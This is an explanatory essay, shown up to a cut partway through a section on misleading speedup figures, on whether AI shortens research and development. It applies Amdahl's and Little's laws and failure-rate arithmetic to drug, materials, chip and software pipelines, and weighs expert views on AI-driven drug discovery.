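# Measuring Whether AI Shortens Research and Development

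## How the length of research and development is measured

Research and development (R&D) is the work that turns an idea into a product people use. It includes searching for something that might work, testing whether it does, and preparing to make and sell it. In many fields this takes years, and a new drug commonly needs more than a decade. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) at many points in the process, including to propose drug molecules, predict which crystals will be stable, arrange the parts of a chip and write software. They often report that a step takes a fraction of the time it used to. Whether R&D as a whole has become shorter is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the measurement starts and stops.

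The arithmetic relating the length of one step to the length of the whole process is decades older than today's AI. Computer engineers, factory managers and drug-industry analysts developed it, and nearly all of it requires only fractions.

### The path in each field

A drug project usually starts from a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity seems to matter in a disease. Chemists or biologists look for a compound that acts on the target and improve it over many rounds of making and testing. The result is a clinical candidate, the molecule the company will prepare for human trials. Animal tests check that it is safe enough to try in people. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II is the first real test of benefit, and Phase III tries to confirm the benefit in a large group. A regulator reviews the results, and the company has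 to show that it can manufacture the drug reliably. As a rough guide, *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process* allots 4.5 years to discovery, one to preclinical testing, 6.5 to the three trial phases and 1.5 to the time from submission to launch.

A new material, such as a battery electrolyte or an alloy for an engine part, may begin as a prediction that a certain composition will be stable and have a useful property. Someone then has to synthesise it, making a small sample and confirming that it matches the calculation. Scale-up is the search for a way to make the material in bulk, at steady quality and tolerable cost. In qualification, the customer or a certifying body tests the material under the conditions of its intended use, which can be slow for a part with a long service life.

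A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers write the design in a specialised programming language, and verification teams use simulation and mathematical proof to check that it behaves as specified. Engineers then turn the code into a physical layout. The company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, and tests the chips that come back. If the tests find a serious fault, the team has to revise the design and pay for another round of manufacture.

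Software has the shortest path to release. A programmer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, automated tests check it, and the team ships it to users. The team can often withdraw a bad release within hours, much faster than a chip company could withdraw a bad chip.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, and note that an unexpected result can send a project back to forming hypotheses. All the time spent repeating tasks adds to the project's length, so preventing a repeat can save more time than speeding up any single pass through them.

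### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Task time is the time one piece of work takes, such as running an analysis or drafting a test. Stage time is the calendar time a project spends in one step, including the tasks in that step and the waiting between them. End-to-end time is the calendar time from the start of a project until its product is in use. Engineers also use the term cycle time for the calendar time between any two chosen points, so a cycle time means little unless those points are stated.

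Hebenstreit and colleagues collected examples that show how much the speedup of a task can differ from the speedup of the stage it belongs to. One materials laboratory cut the time for sintering (fusing a powder by heat) from between two and six hours to ten minutes, making that task 12 to 36 times faster. In a protein-engineering project, AI proposed variants and learned from the test results. The project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. Its researchers thought it could take two months with better planning, and one to two weeks if the system could run without a break. Most of the difference between six months and two weeks was time when no work was being done on the protein.

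The choice of start and end points matters just as much. In the breakdown above, discovery takes up a third of the 13.5 years from first research to launch. But *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's essay in The Century of Biology, notes that small companies tend to pay for discovery and the early trials and then sell the drug to a large company. For a company that sells after Phase II, discovery takes up nearly half of the time before the sale, so faster discovery is worth correspondingly more. For chips, Wang (2026) proposes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that the measurement end when a responsible reviewer accepts a change, because an AI tool can produce plausible design code in minutes that no one is ready to rely on.

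Throughput is the number of projects finished per unit of time. It can rise even if every project takes as long as before. Suppose a company runs five projects at a time, each lasting ten years, with their starts spread evenly. It finishes one every two years. If it doubles its staff and runs ten projects at a time, it finishes one a year. Its throughput has doubled, but each project still takes ten years.

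People often report a gain in throughput as a gain in speed. For example, Hebenstreit and colleagues list an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, against an estimated half a day for each experiment by hand, and count this as a speedup of about 40 times. The system handled 16 samples in parallel. If it ran full batches back to back, it completed 43 batches at about four and a half hours each. Running samples in parallel would then account for a factor of 16 in the speedup, and a single experiment would have gone less than three times faster. This is a real advantage for a chemist with hundreds of compounds to make, but a much smaller one for a chemist whose next experiment depends on the result of the last.

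The word "throughput" can also be misleading in software. DORA, a long-running research programme on how software teams deliver, uses it for a group of measures that includes change lead time, the time from committing a change (saving it to the shared code) to running it in production. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) notes that change lead time starts only at the commit, so it misses some of the time that AI saves in writing the code.

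### What a faster stage does to the whole

In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued against the idea that computers would gain speed mainly by adding more processors, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions in typical production runs were housekeeping, which moved data around and had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might cut that share by half but was very unlikely to cut it by two thirds. This limited the overall speed to five to seven times that of a sequential machine, however many processors worked on the rest.

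Amdahl's three pages contain no formula, but later writers condensed the argument into one, now known as Amdahl's law. Let *f* be the share of the original time that a new tool affects, and let the tool make that share *s* times faster. Then, counting the old total as 1,

new time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

The first term is the time taken by the unchanged part of the work, and the second is the time taken by the part that is sped up. However large *s* becomes, the new time cannot fall below 1 − *f*, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

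As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a drug path takes 14 years, including 3 years to reach a clinical candidate, so *f* is 3/14, or about 0.21. If AI halves the candidate stage, the path takes 12.5 years. If AI makes that stage ten times faster, the path takes 11.3 years, and a hundredfold gain brings it to just over 11, only about three months less. Even if the stage took no time, 11 years would remain, and the path would be 1.27 times faster than before.

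Speeding up a single task shortens the whole project even less, because the task is only part of a stage and the stage is only part of the project. If computer design of molecules takes up a tenth of those three years, or about sixteen weeks, making it a hundred times faster would cut the total from 14 years to 13.7. If the trials and the gaps between them fill eight of the remaining eleven years, cutting those eight years by less than a fifth would save a year and a half, as much as halving the candidate stage. Wang calculates that if design work is 20% of a chip project and becomes 20 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.235 times faster. The limit is 1.25 times, however fast the design work becomes.

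The formula assumes that steps follow one another, but Wang notes that real workflows don't work this way. A drug company may prepare its factory while Phase III is still running, so preparing the factory faster saves time only if that step would otherwise have finished last. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. If each design round takes half as long, a team may run twice as many rounds, so the design stage takes just as long but the product may be better.

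*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to AI agents, with agents in place of processors and the part of a job that needs fresh human judgement in place of sequential instructions. It contrasts this with Gustafson's law, a 1988 argument that extra processors are better used to do more work in the same time than to do the same work in less time. Applied to R&D, Gustafson's law means running more projects at once.

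### What happens when more projects arrive

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system (*L*) equals the rate at which they arrive (*λ*) times the average time each one spends there (*W*). The operations researcher John Little proved the law in 1961 and restated it as *L* = *λW* in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011). Factory managers usually use the departure rate instead, and calculate the average time in the system by dividing the average number of items in it by the rate at which they leave. For example, if a shop holds 60 customers on average and 120 leave each hour, customers stay for half an hour on average.

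The proof starts with the total time that all items spend in the system. Dividing this total by the length of the observation gives the average number of items present, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average stay. Little explains that both averages come from the same total because an item in a queue is also an item that is waiting. The proof does not depend on the order of service or on evenly spaced arrivals.

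By this law, if a company has 30 projects in the candidate stage and each takes three years, ten leave the stage every year. If AI halves that time and the company keeps 30 projects going, 20 leave every year. The next step is a first human trial that lasts one year, and the company has the staff, hospital sites and money to start only ten of these a year. Before the change, the ten projects that arrived each year could start their trials at once and finish a year later. Afterwards, 20 arrive each year but only ten can start, so the number waiting grows by ten a year.

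| Time since arrivals doubled | Projects in the step, including those waiting | Time a newly arrived project will spend there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 | 1 year |
| 1 year | 20 | 2 years |
| 2 years | 30 | 3 years |
| 5 years | 60 | 6 years |

The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the company takes projects in order and drops none. The step still finishes ten projects a year. A project that reaches it eighteen months after the doubling waits eighteen months for a place, which exactly cancels the time it saved in the candidate stage. Projects that arrive later take longer from start to finish than projects did before the company had the tool.

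A sensible company would not let the line grow for five years. It would pay for more trial places, start fewer projects or reject more of them before the trial. But these are decisions about the slow step, and they don't follow automatically from speeding up the fast step. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Pablo Lubroth, the long-time analyst of drug-industry productivity expects this kind of backlog or oversupply elsewhere if AI changes the cost and speed of some parts of the process.

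Waiting times grow well before a step reaches full capacity, because work arrives unevenly and a nearly full step has hardly any spare capacity to catch up. Little shows this with measurements from a computer server whose response time rose slowly as requests increased, then rose sharply near 18 requests a second. Little thinks long queues also slowed the server itself, because keeping track of the waiting requests used memory and processing time.

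Alenezi simulated the same effect in a software team of eight developers and two reviewers, where AI cut the time to write a change by 40% and developers began the next change immediately. When AI wrote three-quarters of the changes, the typical change took 17.4 working hours from commit to release, up from 15.7 without AI. When AI wrote all of them, the reviewers could no longer keep up, and the average wait for review rose from 2.8 hours to 72. In a second simulated team, which had four reviewers, smaller changes, stronger tests and more frequent releases, having AI write three-quarters of the changes cut the time to release from 5.6 hours to 4.9. None of the model's AI settings was measured directly, so the 72 hours is not a forecast for any real team. The more general result is that the same tool shortened the time to release in one team and lengthened it in the other, depending on the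 capacity of the later stages.

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of the whole process. Some steps are slow because they have limited capacity, such as a fixed number of reviewers, trial sites or test machines. Money can add capacity, and Little's law describes the delay if nobody spends it. Other steps are slow because they last a fixed time. A trial that has to observe patients for two years takes two years even if the company runs ten of them side by side. Amdahl's law is the better guide for these steps. Fields differ in how much they have of each kind. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI may therefore speed up disciplines at different rates, depending on how well each can clear the bottlenecks in checking results, and cites theoretical computer science as a field where progress has been rapid.

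### Failure

The sums so far follow projects that succeed. Most drug projects do not, and attrition, the share of projects that fail at a given stage, has its own arithmetic. If the stages have success rates *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those rates, and

starts needed per success = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …)

Suppose, again with numbers chosen for convenience, that half of all drugs entering trials pass Phase I, a third of those pass Phase II, and three-fifths of those pass Phase III. One in ten then passes all three phases, so it takes ten starts on average to get one drug. If better choices raise the Phase II rate from a third to a half, the overall success rate rises to 15%, and it takes fewer than seven starts.

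A company that can start ten trials a year, each with a one in ten chance of success, gets one successful drug a year on average. Halving the length of the candidate stage doesn't change this, because the company still can't start more trials. A better Phase II success rate that raises the overall chance to 0.15 gives it three drugs every two years from the same number of trials. This increases throughput without shortening any individual project. For a disease where attempts come one after another, the better rate also saves time. The average number of failures before the first success falls from nine to between five and six, so patients wait through over three fewer failed projects.

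Szalay, writing for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step of discovery, for instance from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. By the formula, each step would then need about 8% fewer starts, so halving the number of starts would take eight or nine steps. The estimate is plausible if discovery is divided into many small steps, but too optimistic for a path with four or five stages, unless they fail more than 30% of the time. Szalay adds that in the earliest phases, running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano compared the stages in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) and concluded that success rates in clinical trials matter most, so the choice of compound to take forward matters more than speed or cost. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* likewise separates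 a trial's chance of success, which depends on the drug, from its speed, which depends on how people run it.

Scannell described a weakness of the formula to Lubroth. Financial models of drug development multiply the stages' success rates as though they were independent, but companies run Phase II precisely because its result helps predict the result of Phase III. Scannell calculates each rate as the chance that the drug is good times the chance that the trial passes a good drug, plus the chance that the drug is bad times the chance that the trial passes a bad one.

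A phase's pass rate depends on how many of the drugs entering it are good. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are good, and Phase II passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then 8 good and 27 bad drugs enter Phase III. If Phase III passes 90% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones, 28% of those that enter will pass. If better selection puts 20 good drugs among the 100, Phase II passes 16 good and 24 bad, and the Phase III pass rate rises to 42%, even though the trial itself is unchanged. Multiplying the pass rates still gives the right total for a past set of projects. But it gives the wrong total when someone estimates the effect of an improvement by raising one rate and leaving the later ones unchanged. In this example, that would undervalue the better selection.

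Selection depends on the quality of the tests, which in drug discovery use cells, animals and computer models in place of patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated the effect of raising the correlation between a test's results and usefulness in people from 0.5 to 0.6. This often improves the odds of picking a useful drug more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. An AI tool that sends ten times as many molecules into an unchanged test can therefore help less than a modest improvement to the test.

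## Four views on whether AI shortens development

Amdahl's law and Little's law can be used to work out whether AI shortens development only if the inputs are known, and R&D experts disagree about those inputs. Research heads at large drug companies think AI has already made development faster. Many investors and drug scientists argue that projects lose the time saved in the laboratory while waiting for human trials. The leaders of two AI companies and campaigners for trial reform expect trials to get faster too, but disagree about what will speed them up. A fourth group thinks nobody can tell yet. Most of the debate is about drugs, and nearly all its participants have a financial or professional interest in the answer.

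### Development is already getting faster

The research heads say the repeated rounds of designing, making and testing molecules are a slow and expensive part of finding a drug. They say AI shortens this loop because better predictions let a team reach a good molecule in fewer rounds, and because each round takes less time. These gains multiply. Novo Nordisk reports going from about eight rounds of eight weeks to three rounds of four, which would cut the loop from 64 weeks to 12, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a republished Reuters article.

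Every round also produces data that can improve the next round's predictions. Robert Plenge, who runs research at Bristol Myers Squibb, wants to connect the company's models to automated laboratories, which would speed up this cycle. Data from old projects helps too. Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at Novartis, told Reuters that the company had long held a lot of data and could now use it in a much more sophisticated way. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), chief executive of the biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics, warns sceptics that expertise tempts people to judge new tools by old assumptions.

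Some of the savings come later in development, during clinical trials, where better chemistry could not have produced them. Sanofi says its AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug, and saved at least a year. But this is one drug, and Sanofi made the estimate itself by comparing against a study it never ran.

Companies that use AI to design chips make a similar case. They say AI does parts of the layout and checking much faster, and the better chips then run the AI that helps design the next ones. OpenAI, which used its own models to help design a chip, also sells those models.

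The drug companies have their own reasons to promote their results. Anthropic, an AI company, has opened a drug laboratory, and GSK's chief scientist, Tony Wood, calls it "another competitor". Some of the research heads told Reuters that decades of experience and data give their companies an advantage over companies like Anthropic. That claim is more convincing if AI works well on their data.

Their forecasts are more modest than the headline claim that AI has cut early work by as much as half. Matt Truppo, who leads AI strategy for Sanofi's R&D, expects early-discovery times to fall by 20% to 25% within two years, and perhaps by half within five. If discovery takes 4.5 years of a 13.5-year path, cutting all of discovery by a quarter would save a little over a year.

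The Century of Biology, written by an investor, makes a narrower case for faster discovery, based on who pays for it. It estimates that non-clinical research makes up about 30% of spending at a small company that sells its drug after Phase II, so improving discovery matters more to such a company than the average drug budget suggests. A 2024 report for the US health department put the non-clinical share of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug at about 7%. The Century of Biology also notes that better tools have raised success rates before. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times more likely to succeed.

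This investor backs young discovery companies, so the argument is also a case for the investor's own portfolio, but it is a careful one. In the base case, AI companies do at least as well as their conventional rivals, and some do much better. The most optimistic case depends on both faster discovery and regulators making trials easier.

### Trials and testing set the pace

Bruce Booth invests in early-stage biotech companies and describes himself as a believer in AI for biology. But in October 2026 he published an essay predicting that AI would worsen the drug industry's productivity for three to five years before improving it. Pearlman (2026) sets out his reasoning in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*.

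AI lets a small team design molecules that once required a large research organisation. But the models learn from what scientists already know, so they work best on familiar targets and types of molecule, and Booth thinks they predict poorly elsewhere. New candidates therefore cluster on targets that are already popular. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the top eight targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each. These programmes compete for the same toxicology laboratories, manufacturing specialists and trial patients. Many will end up with a drug no better than the one doctors already prescribe.

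Booth calls this "drug abundance", and his main complaint is that investors as a group will lose money. He accepts that patients may gain, because the best drugs may come out of a crowded field. Crowding lengthens individual projects only if they have to wait for patients or laboratory time, and Booth expects competition for both. He invests in young companies, so he has a stake in how many rivals other people fund, but he also believes in AI and gains little by predicting several bad years for it.

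Pearlman supports the forecast with a parallel from 2001, when Lehman Brothers and McKinsey warned that the human genome sequence would flood the industry with unvalidated targets. Nobody would have shown that acting on these targets helps patients, but the two firms expected companies to pursue them anyway and have more failures, higher costs and longer timelines. He thinks the industry's later record seems to bear this out.

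The record is less tidy than Booth's parallel suggests. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, a trend they called Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards). Scannell told Lubroth that the fall lasted until about 2010 and that the figure has been roughly flat since. The decline therefore began half a century before the genome sequence and stopped about a decade after it. Financial returns fit the parallel better, since they started to slip around 2000.

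The two floods also differ in how their drugs fail. A drug aimed at an unvalidated target tends to fail in Phase II because the target turns out not to matter. A drug aimed at a crowded target may work well and still lose to a rival. Booth could therefore be right about returns even if trial success rates hold steady.

Scannell thinks something like Booth's crowding has already happened in cancer. High US prices drew in so much money that companies now develop many candidates against a limited set of targets. He suspects that more of these candidates fail as a result and that the average company earns little, but he has not seen a proper analysis of this.

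David Pearlman, a scientist who writes about drug discovery from inside the industry, makes an argument that doesn't depend on crowding. Even if AI spread its candidates over thousands of new targets, he argues, each would still have to be shown to work in people. Drug developers have never been short of ideas, but they know too little about whether the human body will tolerate a molecule and, above all, whether acting on its target will help the patient. AI is good at filling gaps between known examples, but scientists have measured so little of human biology that it has few examples to work from. A better-designed molecule cannot make up for a wrong idea about the disease, and more money from investors does not increase the number of patients or trial sites.

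People who work on the later stages have said similar things for years. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Ben Liu, the company's chief executive, says he offered a promising academic drug to a large company, which answered that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Formation Bio's business is faster drug development, so it benefits if people believe this. The comparison between drugs in development and approvals also needs care, because drugs approved this year entered the pipeline many years ago, so a recent rise in candidates could not yet have raised approvals. Mahajan's *AI After Drug Development* agrees that finding candidates is rarely the problem. Mahajan works for Noetik, which uses AI to develop cancer therapies, so his interest lies in AI that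 helps with the harder steps.

The best example in Pearlman's *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (2026) is torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug meant to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Pearlman recounts that it raised HDL by 72% in its main trial, as designed, but Pfizer had to stop the trial early because patients on the drug were dying at a rate 58% higher than those on placebo. The drug had also stimulated an unrelated hormonal pathway.

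The case shows why nobody should skip the trial. It is weaker evidence that AI can't help, because the harm Pearlman describes came from something the molecule did besides hitting its target. Predicting such side effects is a problem of molecular design, and AI might get better at it.

#### Why faster laboratory work can mislead

Scannell objects that the laboratory tests used to choose which molecules reach patients are poor guides to human results. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, and he presumes that nearly all of those drugs worked well in the mice and cells on which researchers first tried them. Searching faster with the same tests therefore finds more molecules that pass them and then fail in patients. In his words, training AI on data from poor models "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

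He thinks people miss this because they picture R&D as a production line, where shorter cycles and more items mean more output. He sees it as a series of decisions, where the quality of the evidence matters more than the pace. His calculation with Bosley on the value of better tests is based on this reasoning.

Scannell tests the research heads' argument about faster loops against the history of drug discovery. In the early 1970s James Black's group was developing drugs to reduce stomach acid, and as Scannell recalls hearing from a member of the team, they did some of the work in live animals. A single experiment measured acid production, how the body handled the compound, and side effects. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned a great deal from it. By the 1980s and 1990s companies had switched to quick, cheap tests of how strongly a compound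 binds to a single protein. They got through far more compounds, but in the early days they often perfected the binding first and found out too late that the compound had other faults they could not fix. Productivity fell throughout this period. It had already been falling, so the switch cannot explain the whole decline, but faster loops did not reverse it.

Scannell does not think AI has to repeat the mistake. He is enthusiastic about companies that first build a test that reflects human disease and then use AI to run it at scale. He advises several such firms, used to run a consultancy on the validity of disease models, and now leads Etheros, a small biotech. He has earned his living from the idea that better tests matter, but the mathematics behind it holds regardless.

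One of his explanations for Eroom's law would hold even if every laboratory test were perfect. Each new drug has to improve on the existing ones, most of them cheap generics that doctors are happy to keep prescribing. As medicines get better, they become harder to improve on, and companies move into harder diseases. AI may help a company develop a better drug, but it will also help competitors improve the drugs it has to beat.

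### The slow stages can get faster too

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists things that would hold back even a very intelligent machine. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are often missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He notes that experiments on humans often take years, and sometimes decades.

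His argument starts from "powerful AI", his term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, order materials and direct experiments, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to think of it as a biologist who plans the research, in answer to the objection that software can only analyse the data people give it.

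He claims that most progress in biology comes from very few discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these are mostly new ways to measure or change living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries more than slow experiments do, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many groups could pursue them at once, and he estimates that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold.

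Over time, he expects AI to find ways around the slow steps as well. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, help improve the trial system, or advance the science enough that people need fewer or cheaper trials. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying this would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

Amodei looks at past discoveries and finds that cleverer people could have made them sooner. This evidence is suggestive, but it leaves out discoveries that require data nobody has collected yet, so it probably overstates how much intelligence alone can do.

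Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that regulators designed the approval process around drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and that much of it may be unnecessary for drugs that clearly work. He also speculated that clinical trials might come to take about a year.

As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs to show that a drug works is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

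Amodei also told Patel that he expects the approval pipeline to get "jammed up" as AI speeds up discovery, which is close to what Booth predicts. He worries less than Booth about how long the jam will last, at least in rich countries, because he thinks regulators there find it hard to block a product that is clearly the best available and worth a lot of money.

Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind and founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company. In April 2025 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so". He bases this partly on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, a problem scientists had struggled with for decades.

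David Shaywitz, a columnist on the drug industry, thinks AlphaFold is a poor guide to the rest of drug development. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), he explains that AI does best with plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and quick, cheap, reliable feedback. AlphaFold could learn from decades of experimental results on protein structure, but much less data exists for most of the questions that decide whether a drug helps a patient.

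Both men have a lot at stake in their forecasts. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Isomorphic had received the year's two largest investments in biotech. Anthropic, which works on new drugs of its own and with partners, held a $1.5 trillion initial public offering the same week. In August, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). He saw only "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine.

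That same day he wrote that curing most human disease in about five to ten years was possible. Pearlman mocks Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts because they came 16 months apart but gave the same horizon. This is a little unfair, since the forecasts are from different people and Amodei's essay counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. But few people will agree on when it arrives, so it will be hard to say when his forecast has failed. Aliza Apple, who runs an Eli Lilly programme that shares its AI models with smaller companies, offered a simpler test, telling Reuters that "it would be great for them to cure one" disease.

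#### Changing the rules

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist, agrees that the slow stages can get faster, but thinks Amodei is wrong about how to speed them up. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) compares medicine with housing, where builders have had the technology for better homes for decades, but homes cost more than ever because the obstacles are political. She says trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research will not change that.

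Her most telling example, in the article for Asimov Press, is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries that loses bone much as women do after menopause. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 58%. Amodei hopes AI will create roughly this situation for every disease, so that companies can rely on a drug before its big trial starts. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so to show that a drug prevents them, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

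The osteoporosis case weakens Amodei's argument but doesn't refute it, because a smaller trial would still be enough for a much more effective drug. Teslo grants that a company can sometimes stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doesn't consider that a general solution.

She would rather change what trials have to measure and what permission they need. A surrogate endpoint is an early sign, such as bone density, that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, such as fractures. Regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study she cites found 112% more private R&D investment in blood cancers, and estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises investment by 7% to 23%. If these figures are right, slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on.

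Teslo also wants small early trials to start faster, for instance by letting companies notify the regulator instead of waiting for its permission, as Australia does. Those trials produce the human data that AI models lack, so she thinks starting them sooner would improve the models. On this point her view is close to Scannell's, though he looks to better laboratory tests rather than more tests in people.

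Teslo offers China as a natural experiment. A decade ago Chinese companies had no share of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, and now they have more than half. She credits faster trials, which probably helped, but China's research spending and workforce also grew over those years, so the deal count doesn't show how much faster trials contributed. She co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for reforms to speed up trials.

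Scannell doubts that anyone can forecast this change, whichever approach people take. He distinguishes problems like the Apollo moon landing, which engineers can solve with enough money, from changes like building a modern healthcare system, where economics, rules and working methods all have to change together. He puts AI in drug R&D in the latter group and calls the wilder forecasts "preposterous".

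### The data cannot yet decide

Some specialists would not back any of these positions until more drugs have been through trials. Shaywitz wrote a 2026 review with Scannell and Andreas Bender that called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". He has also asked why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in its productivity statistics, echoing the economist Robert Solow's 1980s remark about computers. Because Scannell co-wrote the review, its caution is not entirely independent of the positions above.

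The case for waiting is that drugs take a long time to develop. If development takes 13.5 years, a project that began in January 2020 would reach patients in mid-2033. If AI halved the 4.5 years of discovery, the drug would reach them in spring 2031. Pearlman notes that no AI-designed drug had won approval by September 2026, but on this timeline none would have, even if AI were working well. The lack of approvals is evidence only against predictions that AI would cut total development time by about half or more.

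*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the review's statement that many AI proponents promised meaningfully shorter timelines. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have advanced beyond Phase II.

Counts of drugs in trials are also weak evidence on whether AI shortens development. Researchers found 129 AI-enabled candidates in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. By Little's law, the increase could mean that more drugs are entering trials or that each is staying longer. The total also depends on what counts as an AI drug. In a Phase III trial by Moderna and Merck, AI picks the tumour targets for each patient's treatment, which Primack and Rychlewski consider more a way of making decisions for individuals than AI drug development.

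Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, expects a sharp rise in AI drugs over the next one to three years. He told Reuters that he didn't know whether they would succeed more often than other drugs. He did not expect them to be approved any sooner, because of bottlenecks in human trials and at regulators.

Scannell borrows a comparison from Shaywitz that suggests the wait for gains could be long. When American factories adopted electricity, owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, and productivity barely changed. The large gains came over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. If drug companies are still at the one-big-motor stage, weak results today are a poor guide to results in 2040. But an optimist could use the same comparison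 to explain away any disappointing result, so it is not evidence that the gains will come.

### Where the four views part

*Are the reported speedups real?* Hardly anyone denies that AI speeds up molecular design, and Pearlman calls it a very good idea machine. People disagree about how large the speedup is. Companies measured their own speedups from starting points they chose, and Truppo's forecast for Sanofi is well below the largest claims. Comparing similar projects with and without AI over the same years would help more than further announcements.

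*Do the time savings last to the end of development?* Booth and Amodei both expect a backlog and differ mainly over how long it will last. If Booth is right, the wait between choosing a clinical candidate and starting its first trial should grow at companies that now produce many more candidates. Skipping a study saved Sanofi time in the trials themselves, so that kind of saving would last.

*Does AI lower failure rates?* The research heads hope so, and Amodei's forecast depends on it. Pearlman notes that in a small sample so far, AI-discovered molecules have done about as well as others in Phase II. Anyone counting failures will have to record the reason for each, because a company may drop a drug that works if a competitor's is better. Booth expects many such cases.

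The optimists disagree about whether people can shorten the slow stages. Amodei expects better drugs to make trials smaller, while Teslo thinks little will change until regulators accept earlier evidence of benefit. Pearlman doubts that any amount of money could greatly increase the number of patients and trial sites. Chip and materials companies face a similar question about manufacturing and qualification.

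## What can make a measured speedup misleading

A company can time its projects honestly and still report a speedup that AI had little to do with. The errors come from where the measurement starts and ends, what the company compares itself with, and which projects it leaves out. Most of them overstate how much AI speeds up the work, but a few can hide a real gain.

### Where the clock starts and stops

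Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has at least two published discovery times. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, reports the company's claim that this took under 18 months. Live in the Future's *173 AI-Designed Drugs Are Now in Human Trials* (2026) gives 30 months because it counts up to the first dose in a person. Neither figure is much help in predicting when patients might get the drug. The first Phase III patient took it in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). That trial alone should take longer than the 30 months from choosing the target to the first human dose.

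The same time saving gives a smaller speedup when the measurement ends later in the project. The 13.5-year drug path described earlier includes 4.5 years of discovery and one year of preclinical testing. If AI cuts discovery by two years, the project is 1.8 times faster measured to the end of discovery, about 1.6 times faster to the first human dose, and 1.17 times faster to launch. All three figures are correct, but only the last describes end-to-end time.

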